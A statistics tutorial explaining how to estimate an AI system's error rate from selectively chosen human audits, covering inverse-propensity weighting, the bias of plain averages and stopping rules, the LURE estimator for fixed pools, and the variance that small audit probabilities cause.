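# Estimating an AI model's error rate from adaptively chosen human audits with inverse-propensity weights

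## Why the audited cases alone give the wrong error rate

Inverse-propensity weighting estimates a population average when some members were more likely to be measured than others. It weights each measured member in proportion to one over its probability of selection. Here, the population is all the outputs an AI system has produced, and a human measures an output by auditing it to determine whether it is an error. The error rate, θ, is the share of all outputs, audited or not, that a human auditor would judge to be errors.

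Audits are scarce because people review cases slowly. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a call-centre supervisor who can review a few dozen calls a day out of thousands. Its illustrative prices are one cent for a score from a large language model and twenty cents for a human review. Organisations in this position usually score every case automatically and send the doubtful ones to people, which the paper calls "observe-then-escalate" and describes as standard in service operations. The choice of cases also changes over time. If early audits find many errors in answers about refunds, the auditor will start checking more of those answers.

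The audit probability, or propensity, π_t is the probability that output t is audited. The auditor sets π_t using the observables and the history. The observables are what is known about the output before the audit, such as its text, a risk score, or an automated judge's grade. The history is everything recorded before that output, including earlier audit results. π_t cannot depend on the result of output t's own audit, because that result is not yet known.

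An estimate of θ can be wrong because of bias or variance. Both describe the estimates we would get if we repeated the whole audit many times, randomly choosing which outputs to check each time. The bias is the difference between the average of these estimates and the true θ. The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, and its square root, the standard error, measures the same spread in percentage points. Checking more outputs normally reduces the standard error but does not necessarily change the bias.

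### One population, three audit designs

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs and the budget covers 1,000 audits. A risk score flags 1,000 of the outputs, and 20% of those are errors, compared with 1% of the other 9,000. That makes 200 errors among the flagged outputs and 90 among the unflagged, so the true error rate is 290 out of 10,000, or 2.9%. The auditor does not know these error counts in advance.

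Designs A, B and C are three ways to allocate the audit budget. Each uses 1,000 audits on average. The plain average is the number of errors found divided by the number of audits.

| Design | Audit probability, flagged / unflagged | Expected audits, flagged / unflagged | Expected errors found | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 / 0.10 | 100 / 900 | 29 | 2.9% |
| B | 0.55 / 0.05 | 550 / 450 | 114.5 | 11.5% |
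| C | 0.91 / 0.01 | 910 / 90 | 182.9 | 18.3% |

Design A is uniform auditing, which gives every output the same audit probability, so its plain average is right. Design C finds more than six times as many errors as design A for the same money, which is a good reason to prefer it when the aim is to fix errors. But the more the auditor concentrates on flagged outputs, the closer the plain average moves to 20%, the error rate among flagged outputs alone.

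The standard error does not reflect this bias. Under design B, the standard error is at most about one percentage point, so an analyst who treated the audits as a random sample would report an error rate of roughly 11.5%, give or take two points, even though that estimate is more than eight points too high.

The figures follow from a general formula. Let Y be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and let E[·] stand for the average over all outputs. As the number of outputs grows under an unchanging audit rule, the share that people audit approaches E[π], and the share that people both audit and find to be errors approaches E[πY]. The plain average is the ratio of the two, so it approaches

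E[πY] / E[π].

For design B the numerator is 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.01145 and the denominator is 0.10, which gives 11.45%. Subtracting θ from the ratio leaves Cov(π, Y) / E[π], the covariance between audit probability and error divided by the average audit probability. The bias therefore vanishes in the limit only if audit probability and error are uncorrelated. Choosing audits with a risk score that predicts errors makes them correlated, and a better score increases the bias.

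Under design B, ten times as many outputs and ten times as many audits would cut the standard error to about a third, but the plain average would still be centred on 11.5%. Ao and colleagues prove that such a bias can persist however many audits are done. In their example, Y is a quality score between 0 and 1, and a judge's scores are spread evenly over the same range. People audit every output that the judge scores above 0.5 and a small fraction of the rest. The true mean is 0.5 whether true quality equals the judge's score or one minus that score. As the small fraction shrinks towards zero, the plain average approaches 0.75 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. The direction of the bias therefore depends on how the judge's score relates to true quality, which is what the auditor is trying to learn.

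Averaging only the audited cases can also reverse a comparison between systems. Ao and colleagues construct two configurations with true means of 0.5 and 0.625. With a one-in-ten audit rate below the cut-off, their formulas give plain averages of about 0.70 and 0.32, so the worse configuration appears much better.

Machine-learning researchers faced the same problem when they began choosing which test examples to label. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Active Testing* that labelling the examples a model is least certain about will probably overstate its average loss, because those examples tend to be harder than the rest. They add that the effect is stronger for overconfident models, so it can also distort comparisons between models.

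Choosing which outputs to audit based on earlier results adds a further bias, which can make the measured error rate too low. Suppose an auditor wants a separate error rate for each of many topics, and the true rate is 10% in every one. The auditor checks one output per topic, checks nine more if the first is an error, and otherwise moves on. On average, nine topics in ten have a measured rate of 0%. The tenth averages 19%, since it has one certain error and nine further draws at 10%. The average across topics is therefore 1.9%, well below the true 10%, because the auditor samples further when the first output is an error, which dilutes that error, but stops when the first output is correct. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that sample means are biased downwards under natural conditions on the collection rule, as when a clinical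 trial assigns more patients to treatments that look promising. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) traces the bias to the same mechanism, in which further sampling dilutes some first impressions more than others.

Pooling the audits from all topics would recover the 10% in this example, but only because the topics are alike. When topics differ, the rule assigns more audits to those with higher error rates, so the pooled estimate is too high, as in designs B and C.

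### Why the automated score cannot settle the matter

Judge scores alone cannot, in general, replace the audits, even though the judge scores every output. Ao and colleagues show this with two configurations whose judge scores are 0 or 1 with equal probability. For one, true quality is 0.2 when the score is 0 and 1.0 when the score is 1, a mean of 0.6. For the other, the corresponding values are 0 and 0.8, a mean of 0.4. If these quality values are swapped between the configurations, the scores have the same distribution as before, but the better configuration is now the worse one. A procedure that uses only the scores cannot distinguish the two cases, so in at least one of them it must pick the wrong configuration at least half the time, however many scores it collects.

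The running example has the same gap. If 10% of outputs are flagged, the error rate among the unflagged outputs could be either 1% or 5%. The overall rate would be 2.9% in the first case and 6.5% in the second.

Some human labels are needed, then, and one option is to spend them on measuring the judge. Write q for the share of outputs that the judge flags, s for the share of errors that it flags (its sensitivity) and f for the share of correct outputs that it flags (its false-positive rate). Then q = sθ + f(1 − θ), and so

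θ = (q − f) / (s − f).

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives this relation for a judge that accepts correct answers, and the algebra is the same here. In the running example, s is 200/290, or 69%, and f is 800/9,710, or 8.2%, so the formula gives 2.9%. The result is sensitive to f. If the analyst had measured f as 6% on another sample, the formula would give 6.4%.

How informative a flag is depends on the difference s − f, not on its overall accuracy. The flag in the example is correct on 91.1% of outputs. A judge that never flagged anything would be correct on 97.1% but would carry no information, because s and f would both be zero.

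The method is useful when the measured s and f apply to the outputs in question. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats a human-labelled calibration set as essential, and finds ranges of judge accuracy in which the corrected estimate has a smaller variance than human labels alone. But rates measured on one set of outputs often do not hold for another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) studies judges of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks through sequences of actions. It cites an earlier analysis of three judges of web agents, in which sensitivity fell from 0.84–0.88 on the shortest third of action sequences to 0.18–0.48 on the longest third. The correction will therefore be wrong for an agent that works in longer sequences than those in the calibration sample.

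Ameur and colleagues tested the standard correction on their own partly simulated benchmark of four agents, using perfectly measured calibration rates. Its estimate of an agent's success rate was still biased by up to 0.245, and it ranked the four agents correctly in none of 250 runs. Weighted estimates from randomised human audits had a bias below 0.003. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports a similar failure when comparing successive versions of agents on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software-repair tasks. Reusing the old version's calibration increased the error of the comparison in 59 of 60 combinations of judge and version pair.

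If the calibration sample contains no outputs of a certain kind, the data may only narrow the rate to a range. In one worked case from Ameur and colleagues, the true success rate is 0.525 and the range is 0.445 to 0.645. Extrapolating from short sequences gives 0.431, which is outside that range.

Ameur and colleagues show that the pattern of agreement among three judges can identify the error rate without human labels, provided that each judge does better than chance and that their mistakes are independent for a given true answer and type of output. Language models tend to violate the independence condition. The public data they cite show substantial dependence between judges, two of which share an underlying model. In a simulation, increasing the dependence raised the average error of the three-judge estimate from 0.0085 to 0.0343, while that of a 10% randomised audit stayed below 0.01.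 Ameur and colleagues recommend the audit as the default and the panel of judges as a check on it.

### Where the remedy comes from

The audit can stay selective if each audited error is counted as 1/π errors, where π is that case's chance of being audited. This correction comes from survey statistics. *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years* (de Waal and Scholtus, 2023) dates modern sampling theory to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman, who showed the benefits of dividing a population into groups and sampling at random within each. *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952) then gave an estimator for units with unequal chances of selection, weighting each unit by the inverse of its chance. De Waal and Scholtus concede that the idea now looks "surprisingly simple". It was important because it showed that unequal chances don't bias the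 estimate as long as the statistician knows them and none is zero.

An unaudited output is also a case of missing data. *Estimation of Regression Coefficients When Some Regressors are not Always Observed* (Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao, 1994) applied inverse weights to that problem. The method requires that the chance of a value being missing depend only on recorded information, and that the analyst know this chance or be able to model it. The second requirement can be hard to meet with medical data, but an auditor who selects outputs at random using recorded probabilities meets it automatically. Bang and Robins (2005) credit the 1994 paper and later work with the "augmented" form of the estimator, which adds a prediction for every case to the weighted correction.

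Computer scientists needed the same tool for contextual bandits, systems that choose one action in each situation and learn only that action's reward. An analyst who wants to estimate how a different policy would have performed has a log that contains actions in the proportions the old policy chose them. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) describes using inverse propensity scores, taken from Horvitz and Thompson, to correct those proportions, and combines them with a model of the rewards. It also notes that an analyst can usually model the past policy quite well, which makes the weights usable.

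In these settings the probabilities were often given, but researchers later began choosing them. Kossen and colleagues picked test labels adaptively and removed the bias with related weights, and *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) applied the approach to language models. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, added predictions from a second model to reduce the variance. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, proposed collecting labels mainly where a predictive model is uncertain, using its predictions elsewhere, and correcting with inverse-propensity weights. Their sequential version updates the model as labels arrive.

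Several 2026 papers apply this scheme to human audits of AI outputs, which fit it closely. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) consider a stream of items that language models have already labelled. A person checks each item with a probability that may depend on the models' labels and on every earlier audit. They estimate the average human label, which is θ when the label marks an error. Ao and colleagues use weighted audits to choose between service configurations, and Ameur and colleagues use them to rank agents. All three groups require a minimum audit probability above zero, so even the outputs that look safest may be checked.

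## Running the audit and computing the weighted estimate

Inverse-propensity weights remove the selection bias only if the auditor really used the probabilities on record. The order of the steps ensures this. For each output t, the auditor does the following:

1. Observe the output and log its observables.
2. Compute π_t from the history and the observables.
3. Record π_t.
4. Draw a random number U_t, uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of everything else.
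5. Audit the output if U_t is below π_t, and leave it alone otherwise.
6. Record whether an audit took place and, if so, its result.
7. Update the rule that will set the next probability.

Step 1 applies to every output, including those nobody will check, because the estimate divides by the number of outputs seen.

The rule in step 2 may also use the remaining budget or disagreement between judges. Bad judges can make it a poor rule, which wastes audits but does not bias the estimate. Gao and colleagues prove unbiasedness without assuming that the language-model judges guiding the audit are accurate, calibrated or independent of one another.

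An auditor can easily break the requirement that π_t not depend on output t's own result. Suppose the rule gives an output an audit probability of 0.05, but a reviewer happens to read it, notices a mistake and audits it anyway. Errors are then more likely to be audited than the logged probabilities indicate. If their real probability is 0.10, the estimate counts them double on average. The rule may, however, raise π_t because of a user's complaint that arrives before step 2, since that complaint is an observable.

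The auditor records π_t before the draw because the sampling rule keeps changing. Suppose an output had a 0.5 probability of being audited, the audit found an error, and the updated rule now gives similar outputs a probability of 0.9. An analyst who reconstructed the probability from the new rule would count the error as 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 errors instead of 1/0.5 = 2.

The random number makes π_t a real probability. A rule such as "audit everything with a risk score above 0.7" involves no chance, so its probabilities are all 0 or 1. Auditing every tenth output gives the right frequency, but it can coincide with a pattern in the stream, for instance if every tenth output comes from the same scheduled job. Step 5 allows no discretion because skipped or lost audits can bring the bias back. Late results are less of a problem because the audit rule uses the results received so far, and the final estimate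 is computed once the rest arrive.

When items arrive in a stream, Gao and colleagues first audit at a uniform rate. In their experiments, they do this until they have at least 30 human labels. For each later item, they use a model fitted to the earlier audits to set the audit probability π_t, and then draw at random whether to audit the item. The model doesn't have to be refitted after every item.

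Ao and colleagues compare several service configurations, so they add a first step in which they use the history to choose a configuration. They then draw a case, see the judge's score, and set the audit probability. When one human label, such as the true intent of a customer's request, can score several configurations' outputs on the same case, they choose the set of configurations before drawing the case. They make one random draw to decide whether to collect the label, and give the result the same weight for every configuration in the set.

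### Why no audit probability may be zero

An output with π_t = 0 adds nothing to the estimate even if it is an error, and weighting cannot correct for this. If the auditor in the running example never checked unflagged outputs, the estimate would miss the 90 errors among them and centre on 2.0% instead of 2.9%. The auditor could not detect this gap from the audit results. Ao and colleagues compare their minimum audit probability to the capacity that service teams commonly reserve for monitoring cases that look easy.

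A rule that always picks the riskiest-looking output can be modified to satisfy this condition. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, suggest two ways. One is to pass the scores through a softmax, which turns them into positive probabilities that sum to one. The other is to pick at random with a small probability ε and follow the original rule otherwise. The proof below works with any probability above zero, but how far above zero it should be depends on the variance.

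### The estimate and the proof that it is unbiased

After n outputs, the weighted estimate is

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ A_t Y_t / π_t,

where A_t is 1 if the auditor checked output t and Y_t is 1 if it is an error. Unaudited outputs contribute zero, so the formula never needs their unknown Y_t.

Design B audits flagged outputs with probability 0.55 and unflagged outputs with probability 0.05. Suppose an auditor using it finds 108 errors among the flagged outputs and 5 among the unflagged. Dividing each count by its audit probability gives 108/0.55 ≈ 196 errors and 5/0.05 = 100 errors. The estimated error rate is 296 out of 10,000, or 2.96%. The expected counts are 110 and 4.5, which would give 200 and 90 errors, or a rate of exactly 2.9%.

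To prove this in general, write H_{t−1} for the history before output t and X_t for its observables. The vertical bar means "given". Then

E[A_t Y_t / π_t | H_{t−1}, X_t, Y_t]

= (Y_t / π_t) · E[A_t | H_{t−1}, X_t, Y_t]

= (Y_t / π_t) · P(U_t < π_t | H_{t−1}, X_t, Y_t)

= (Y_t / π_t) · π_t

= Y_t.

The first equality holds because Y_t and π_t are both constants here, with π_t determined by the history and observables. The second restates step 5. The third uses the independence of U_t, since knowing whether the output is an error doesn't change the distribution of this random number. The last requires π_t to be above zero.

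Each term therefore has the right average for its own output. If the outputs form a fixed batch, the terms average to the mean of the Y_t, which is θ by definition. If they are independent draws from an unchanging source, as Gao and colleagues assume, a further step is possible. Given the history, a new output is an error with probability θ, so

E[A_t Y_t / π_t | H_{t−1}] = θ.

Each term is then unbiased for θ, whatever happened before it. In both cases the average of n terms has mean θ, provided the auditor fixed n in advance. If the system's error rate drifts during the audit, the estimate is still unbiased for the period as a whole, but it does not describe the latest outputs.

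### Why adapting to earlier results does no harm

The history influences the estimate through π_t, but π_t is already a known number when the auditor draws U_t, and the proof divides by that same number. The estimate is correct on average given each history, so it is also correct on average across all histories, even though another run of the audit would have produced a different history and π_t.

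The differences A_t Y_t / π_t − θ form a martingale difference sequence, which means that each has mean zero given everything before it. A gambler's winnings from each round of a fair game have the same property. The gambler can change the stakes after any round, which affects how much they can win or lose in the next round, but their average winnings for that round are still zero.

The differences are uncorrelated, though not independent, since an early result can change the spread of a later term. Given the history before t, an earlier difference D_s is constant and the difference D_t has mean zero, so their product has mean zero. The variance of the sum is therefore the sum of the variances.

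Weighting also corrects the topic audit of the previous section, which measured 1.9% instead of 10% because the auditor checked the other nine outputs only if the first was an error. If the auditor instead checks each of those nine with probability 1 when the first is an error and 0.1 when it is correct, and divides the weighted sum by ten in every topic, the mean is 10%. This requires about 2.7 audits per topic on average instead of 1.9.

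### Two outputs, both errors

An audit of two outputs illustrates what unbiasedness guarantees and what it doesn't. Both outputs are errors, so the true error rate is θ = 1. The auditor checks the first output with probability π_1 = 0.5. The probability of checking the second, π_2, is 0.9 if the first audit found an error and 0.1 if the first output was not audited.

| First output | Second output | Probability | Weighted estimate |
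|---|---|---|---|
| Audited | Audited | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | (1/0.5 + 1/0.9) / 2 = 1.56 |
| Audited | Not audited | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | (1/0.5) / 2 = 1 |
| Not audited | Audited | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | (1/0.1) / 2 = 5 |
| Not audited | Not audited | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0 |

The mean is 0.45 × 1.56 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 + 0.45 × 0 = 0.70 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1, as the proof requires. But only one run in twenty gives the correct error rate of 100%. Nearly half give 0%, and one in twenty gives 500%. Unbiasedness describes the average over repetitions of the whole audit. An auditor usually runs the audit only once, and that one estimate can be far from the true error rate.

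The example also shows that the terms are uncorrelated. The first term is 2 or 0 with equal probability, so its variance is 1. The second has a variance of 1/0.9 − 1 = 0.11 after an error and 1/0.1 − 1 = 9 otherwise, or 4.56 on average. The estimate is half the sum of the terms, so if they are uncorrelated, its variance is (1 + 4.56)/4 = 1.39. Computing the variance directly from the table gives the same figure.

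### Stopping when an error turns up

Now suppose the auditor stops as soon as an audit finds an error, and divides by the number of outputs seen so far. With probability 0.5 this happens at the first output, and the estimate is 1/0.5 = 2. Otherwise the auditor goes on to the second output, which has π_2 = 0.1. Overall, the estimate is 5 with probability 0.05 and 0 with probability 0.45. The mean is 0.5 × 2 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.25, which is 25% too high.

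The bias comes from dividing the sum of the terms by the number of outputs seen, because the auditor stops early, and so divides by a smaller number, in runs where the sum is already high. The weights do not cause the bias. When the auditor stops, the sum averages 0.5 × 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5, and the number of outputs seen also averages 1.5, so the sum grows at the correct rate of one per output. Always dividing by two would not remove the bias, since the mean would then be 0.75, because after an early stop the second output had no chance of an audit.

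Stopping an audit at the first error can bias the estimate substantially, even when the auditor checks every output until then and needs no weights. Suppose a long stream of outputs has an error rate θ of 2.9%. If the first error comes at output N, the estimate is 1/N. Its mean is −θ ln θ / (1 − θ), or 10.6%.

Other stopping rules cause less bias. Under uniform auditing with probability 0.1, stopping at the thousandth audit also makes the number of outputs random, but the bias is only roughly 0.9 parts in a thousand, which turns 2.9% into about 2.903%. A more practical problem with a fixed budget is that the number of audits varies when draws are independent. Design B averages 1,000 audits, with a standard deviation of 26. An auditor who cannot exceed 1,000 should plan for about 950, because outputs that arrive after the budget runs out cannot be audited.

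An audit's planned length can be a number of outputs, the end of a batch or a date, as long as the results do not influence it. When an audit covers several systems, the same condition applies to each. An auditor who sends more cases to the systems that look promising breaks this condition, because the results then affect how many outputs each system contributes. For this reason, Ao and colleagues state that their estimate is unbiased at a fixed number of evaluations per configuration. An auditor who wants to watch the results and stop at any time needs confidence bounds designed for that, because ordinary intervals generally lose their stated coverage, as Gao and colleagues note.

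### Auditing a fixed pool without replacement

Often all the outputs exist before the audit begins, as with a test set or last month's logs. The auditor can then pick outputs from this pool one at a time, using the results so far to choose the next one, and stop after exactly M audits. This is called sampling without replacement because the auditor never picks the same output twice.

In a stream, each output has its own draw, and π_t is the chance that output t gets an audit. In a pool of N outputs, q_m(i) is the chance that the m-th audit goes to output i, and these chances sum to one over the outputs not yet audited. The natural counterpart of π_t is the chance that output i is picked at any point in the audit. The auditor generally cannot compute this chance because it depends on what the rule would have done after other picks, and so on the results of audits that never took place.

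Farquhar and colleagues show that instead weighting each audited error by 1/(N q_m) and averaging over the M audits gives a biased estimate. Suppose that a pool contains ten outputs, all errors, and the auditor picks uniformly until the pool is empty. The chances are 1/10 for the first pick, 1/9 for the second and so on, so the weights are 1, 0.9 and so on down to 0.1. Their average is 0.55, so the auditor reports an error rate of 55% when the true rate is 100%.

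This happens because the m-th pick can only reach outputs still in the pool, so its weighted result estimates only the errors that remain. The remedy is to add back the errors already found:

a_m = Y / (N q_m) + (errors found in the first m − 1 audits) / N,

where Y is the result of the m-th audit. Averaging the first part over the possible picks gives

Σ q_m(i) · Y_i / (N q_m(i)) = (errors remaining) / N,

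with the sum running over the outputs still in the pool. The errors remaining and the errors found make up all the errors, so a_m has mean θ given the history. As before, the rule may depend on earlier results, because q_m is a known number when the pick takes place.

Farquhar and colleagues call the average of the a_m the plain unbiased risk estimator, or PURE. An error found early also enters every later a_m, so it counts for more than one found late. Suppose the pool of ten contains one error, and the auditor again picks uniformly until nothing is left. PURE gives 19% if the error comes up first and 1% if it comes up last. The mean over all orders is the correct 10%, but once the auditor has checked the whole pool, the estimate should be 10% whatever the order.

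Their levelled unbiased risk estimator, LURE, removes the flaw. It is the average of v_m Y over the M audits, with weights

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · [1 / ((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1].

The fraction 1/((N − m + 1) q_m) compares a uniform pick with the actual one. It is 1 if the auditor picked uniformly, less than 1 for an output the rule favoured and more than 1 for an output it neglected. To derive the weights, Farquhar and colleagues multiply each a_m by a constant,

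c_m = N(N − M) / ((N − m)(N − m + 1)),

which grows with m and so offsets the extra weight on early finds. The constants sum to M and depend only on N, M and m, never on the results, so the average still has mean θ. They make the expected weight equal to 1 at every position in the sequence. If the auditor picks uniformly, every weight is exactly 1, and the same is true once the auditor has checked the whole pool. LURE also has a lower variance than PURE under a mild condition, roughly that the spread of the weighted results, suitably scaled, does not grow as the audit goes on.

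We can use the running example to compare independent draws with design B. Let N be 10,000 and M be 1,000. Each pick goes to a flagged output with probability 0.55 and to an unflagged one with probability 0.45, and is uniform within each group. Each group then has the same expected number of audits as in design B. The table shows how many percentage points one discovered error adds to the estimate.

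| Method | Flagged error | Unflagged error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws (design B) | 0.018 | 0.20 |
| LURE, 1st audit | 0.026 | 0.19 |
| LURE, 500th audit | 0.018 | 0.20 |
| LURE, 1,000th audit | 0.009 | 0.21 |

With independent draws, an output's weight depends only on its own probability of being drawn, but with LURE it also depends on when the output was audited. By the thousandth audit, more than half of the flagged outputs have left the pool, so the same 0.55 probability is spread over fewer of them. Each remaining flagged output is then more likely to be picked, which lowers its weight.

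Fixing the number of audits also removes a source of noise. Suppose all 10,000 outputs are errors and the auditor checks a tenth of them, chosen uniformly at random. LURE gives exactly 100%. With independent draws, the estimate is the number of audits divided by 1,000, which varies with a standard error of three percentage points. LURE can still give error rates above 100% when some outputs are more likely to be picked than others. For example, if the auditor picks one of two outputs, both errors, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, LURE gives 56% for the likelier pick and 500% for the other.

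Farquhar and colleagues developed these weights for choosing training data. Kossen and colleagues use them to evaluate a trained model. They first train a second model, the surrogate, to predict the correct labels. In each round, they use the surrogate to estimate the evaluated model's loss on every remaining example and pick one with probability proportional to its estimated loss. They then obtain its label, compute v_m and retrain the surrogate with the new label. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues mix in a small uniform probability so that every remaining example has a positive chance of being picked. Retraining is optional. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* builds the surrogate once, by putting a few labelled examples into a language model's prompt, and leaves it unchanged. The weights are valid either way because they depend only on the probabilities used for each pick.

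LURE does require the auditor to settle M beforehand, since M appears in every weight. Its separate terms v_m Y are also not unbiased on their own; only their average is. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, use a construction without these two restrictions. Their main case is a set of 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, each with a species label that an expert may correct. Payments for conservation can depend on such labels. For the error-rate audit they divide the records into 46 groups by submitted label. Before each audit they fix a probability p_g for every group g that still has unaudited records, then draw a group, and then pick one of its R_g remaining records uniformly. Leaving out the predictions they use to reduce the variance, the audit yields the observation

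Z = (errors found so far) / N + R_g / (N p_g) · Y.

A record in group g is picked next with probability p_g / R_g, so R_g / (N p_g) equals 1/(N q_m), and Z without predictions is the a_m of Farquhar and colleagues. Lin and colleagues prove that its mean given the history is θ for any fixed set of true labels, since all the randomness comes from the auditor's picks.

In the running example, with p_g = 0.55 for the flagged group, the first audit gives Z = 0.18 for a flagged error, 2 for an unflagged error and 0 for a correct output. The audit finds a flagged error with probability 0.55 × 0.20 = 0.11 and an unflagged error with probability 0.45 × 0.01 = 0.0045, so the mean of Z is 0.020 + 0.009 = 0.029. A single audit therefore gives an unbiased but very noisy estimate of the 2.9% error rate. Each later Z also has mean θ given everything before it, so the differences Z − θ form a martingale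 difference sequence, as they do with independent draws, and the auditor can use them to update confidence bounds after every audit.

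## Why small audit probabilities make the estimate unstable

The weighted estimate is right on average under designs A, B and C of the running example, but how much the estimate from a single audit is likely to differ from the true 2.9% depends on the audit probabilities, especially the smallest ones. Under design C, which audits unflagged outputs with probability 0.01, each unflagged error found adds one percentage point to the estimate.

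### The variance and range of one term

Output t contributes the term Z_t = A_t Y_t / π_t. Since A_t and Y_t are each 0 or 1, squaring them changes nothing, and Z_t² = A_t Y_t / π_t². Given the history, the observables and Y_t, the average of A_t is π_t, so

E[Z_t² | H_{t−1}, X_t, Y_t] = π_t · Y_t / π_t² = Y_t / π_t.

Averaging over everything else and subtracting the square of the mean gives

Var(Z) = E[Y/π] − θ².

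The terms are uncorrelated, so the variance of the estimate is this quantity divided by n. If the audit rule changes as audits proceed, E[Y/π] averages over histories as well as outputs. *Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2026) gives the same formula for a survey with missing answers. Correct outputs add nothing to E[Y/π], so a low audit probability raises the variance only if some of the outputs it applies to are errors.

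In the running example, flagged errors make up 2% of all outputs and unflagged errors 0.9%. The table shows how much each group adds to E[Y/π].

| Design | Flagged errors, 0.02/π | Unflagged errors, 0.009/π | Variance of one term | Standard error, in percentage points | Largest possible term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.289 | 0.54 | 10 |
| B | 0.036 | 0.180 | 0.216 | 0.46 | 20 |
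| C | 0.022 | 0.900 | 0.921 | 0.96 | 100 |

Moving from design A to design B removes 0.164 from the flagged column and adds 0.090 to the unflagged one, so moderate targeting helps. Moving from B to C removes only another 0.014 from the flagged column and adds 0.720 to the unflagged one. Under design C, the 90 unflagged errors, fewer than 1% of outputs, account for almost all of the variance. Design C would need about 3.2 times as many outputs and audits to match the precision of uniform auditing. With the same budget, targeting becomes less precise than uniform auditing once the audit probability for unflagged outputs falls below about 0.034.

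These figures apply when the auditor treats the outputs as draws from a source and wants to know its long-run error rate. Even a complete audit would then have a standard error of 0.17 points, because another 10,000 outputs would contain a different number of errors. If the auditor wants the error rate of only these 10,000 outputs, the standard errors are slightly smaller, at 0.51, 0.43 and 0.94 points, and the designs rank in the same order.

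The same reversal occurs with real data. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate from a Pew post-election survey. They deliberately trained a predictive model on little data so that its uncertainty scores would be poor, then used those scores to choose whom to ask. The resulting estimate was less precise than one from uniform sampling. They attribute this to some extreme sampling probabilities.

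*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* reports a similar loss in an audit that estimated the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The audit sorted the model's answers into groups by the model's confidence and used 200 human labels. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points when every group received the same number of labels, and 2.46 points when each group received labels in proportion to its size. Bias was near zero in both cases. Equal allocation checked a larger share of the small groups and a smaller share of the large ones, which held most of the answers.

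Unequal audit probabilities can make the estimate unstable even when none is particularly small. *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) describes a survey in which the weighted estimator can have a large variance for this reason.

The last column of the table gives the range. Each term is either zero or 1/π_t, so all terms lie between 0 and 1/π_min. Design B has a smaller variance than design A but twice the range.

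### What one run of design C looks like

The estimates under design C have a standard error of 0.96 points, but they fall into clumps instead of spreading smoothly around 2.9%. The auditor checks 91% of flagged outputs and finds about 182 of the 200 errors among them. After weighting, these errors contribute 2.0 points to the estimate, give or take 0.04. The rest depends on how many of the 90 unflagged errors the auditor finds, which is 0.9 on average. Each has a 0.01 probability of being audited, so the chance of finding none is 0.99^90, or about 0.40.

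| Unflagged errors found | Probability | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | about 2.0% |
| 1 | 0.37 | about 3.0% |
| 2 | 0.17 | about 4.0% |
| 3 or more | 0.06 | about 5.0% or higher |

The estimates average 2.0% plus 0.9 points, which is the correct 2.9%. But in two runs out of five, the estimate leaves out nearly a third of the errors, and in almost a quarter of runs it is more than one percentage point too high. If an organisation ran this audit every month on an unchanging system, it could expect about five estimates near 2% in a year, four near 3% and three of 4% or more. A manager could easily mistake these swings for changes in the system.

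Lowering the smallest audit probability makes the distribution of the estimate more skewed. Suppose the auditor now checks unflagged outputs with probability 0.001 and spends the rest of the budget on flagged ones. In 91% of runs, the audit misses all 90 unflagged errors and the estimate is about 2.0%. In the other 9%, the estimate is about 12% or more, because each unflagged error found adds ten percentage points. The estimate remains unbiased only because rare, very large overestimates balance frequent underestimates.

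Design B gives a much more stable estimate. Its audits find 4.5 unflagged errors on average, each adding 0.2 points to the estimate, and find none in only 1% of runs.

An auditor who runs design C once cannot tell from the result which row of the table applies. When the audit finds no unflagged errors, the audited terms vary little, so a standard error computed from them is only about 0.15 points, and a normal confidence interval around 2.0% excludes the true rate.

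### Variance, range and missing information

Small audit probabilities can cause problems through the variance, the range or a lack of information, and one of these can change without the others. Suppose 50 of the unflagged outputs come from a template that never produces errors, and the auditor lowers their audit probability from 0.05 to 0.001. The variance stays the same because correct outputs contribute nothing to it, but the range grows from 20 to 1,000 because nobody can rule out an error among the 50 before the audit. Some confidence bounds widen in proportion to the range, so they would become fifty times wider even though the estimate is as precise as before.

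A variance bound based only on the range of Y/π can be very pessimistic. If all audit probabilities are at least δ, Datta and Polson bound the variance of the estimate by 1/(nδ²). For design B, this allows a standard error of up to 20 percentage points, although the actual standard error is 0.46 points. Because Y/π is never larger than Y/π_min, the variance is also at most θ/(nπ_min), which limits the standard error for design B to 0.76 points. This second bound is much tighter because it shrinks with the error rate θ, but the auditor has to know something about θ to use it.

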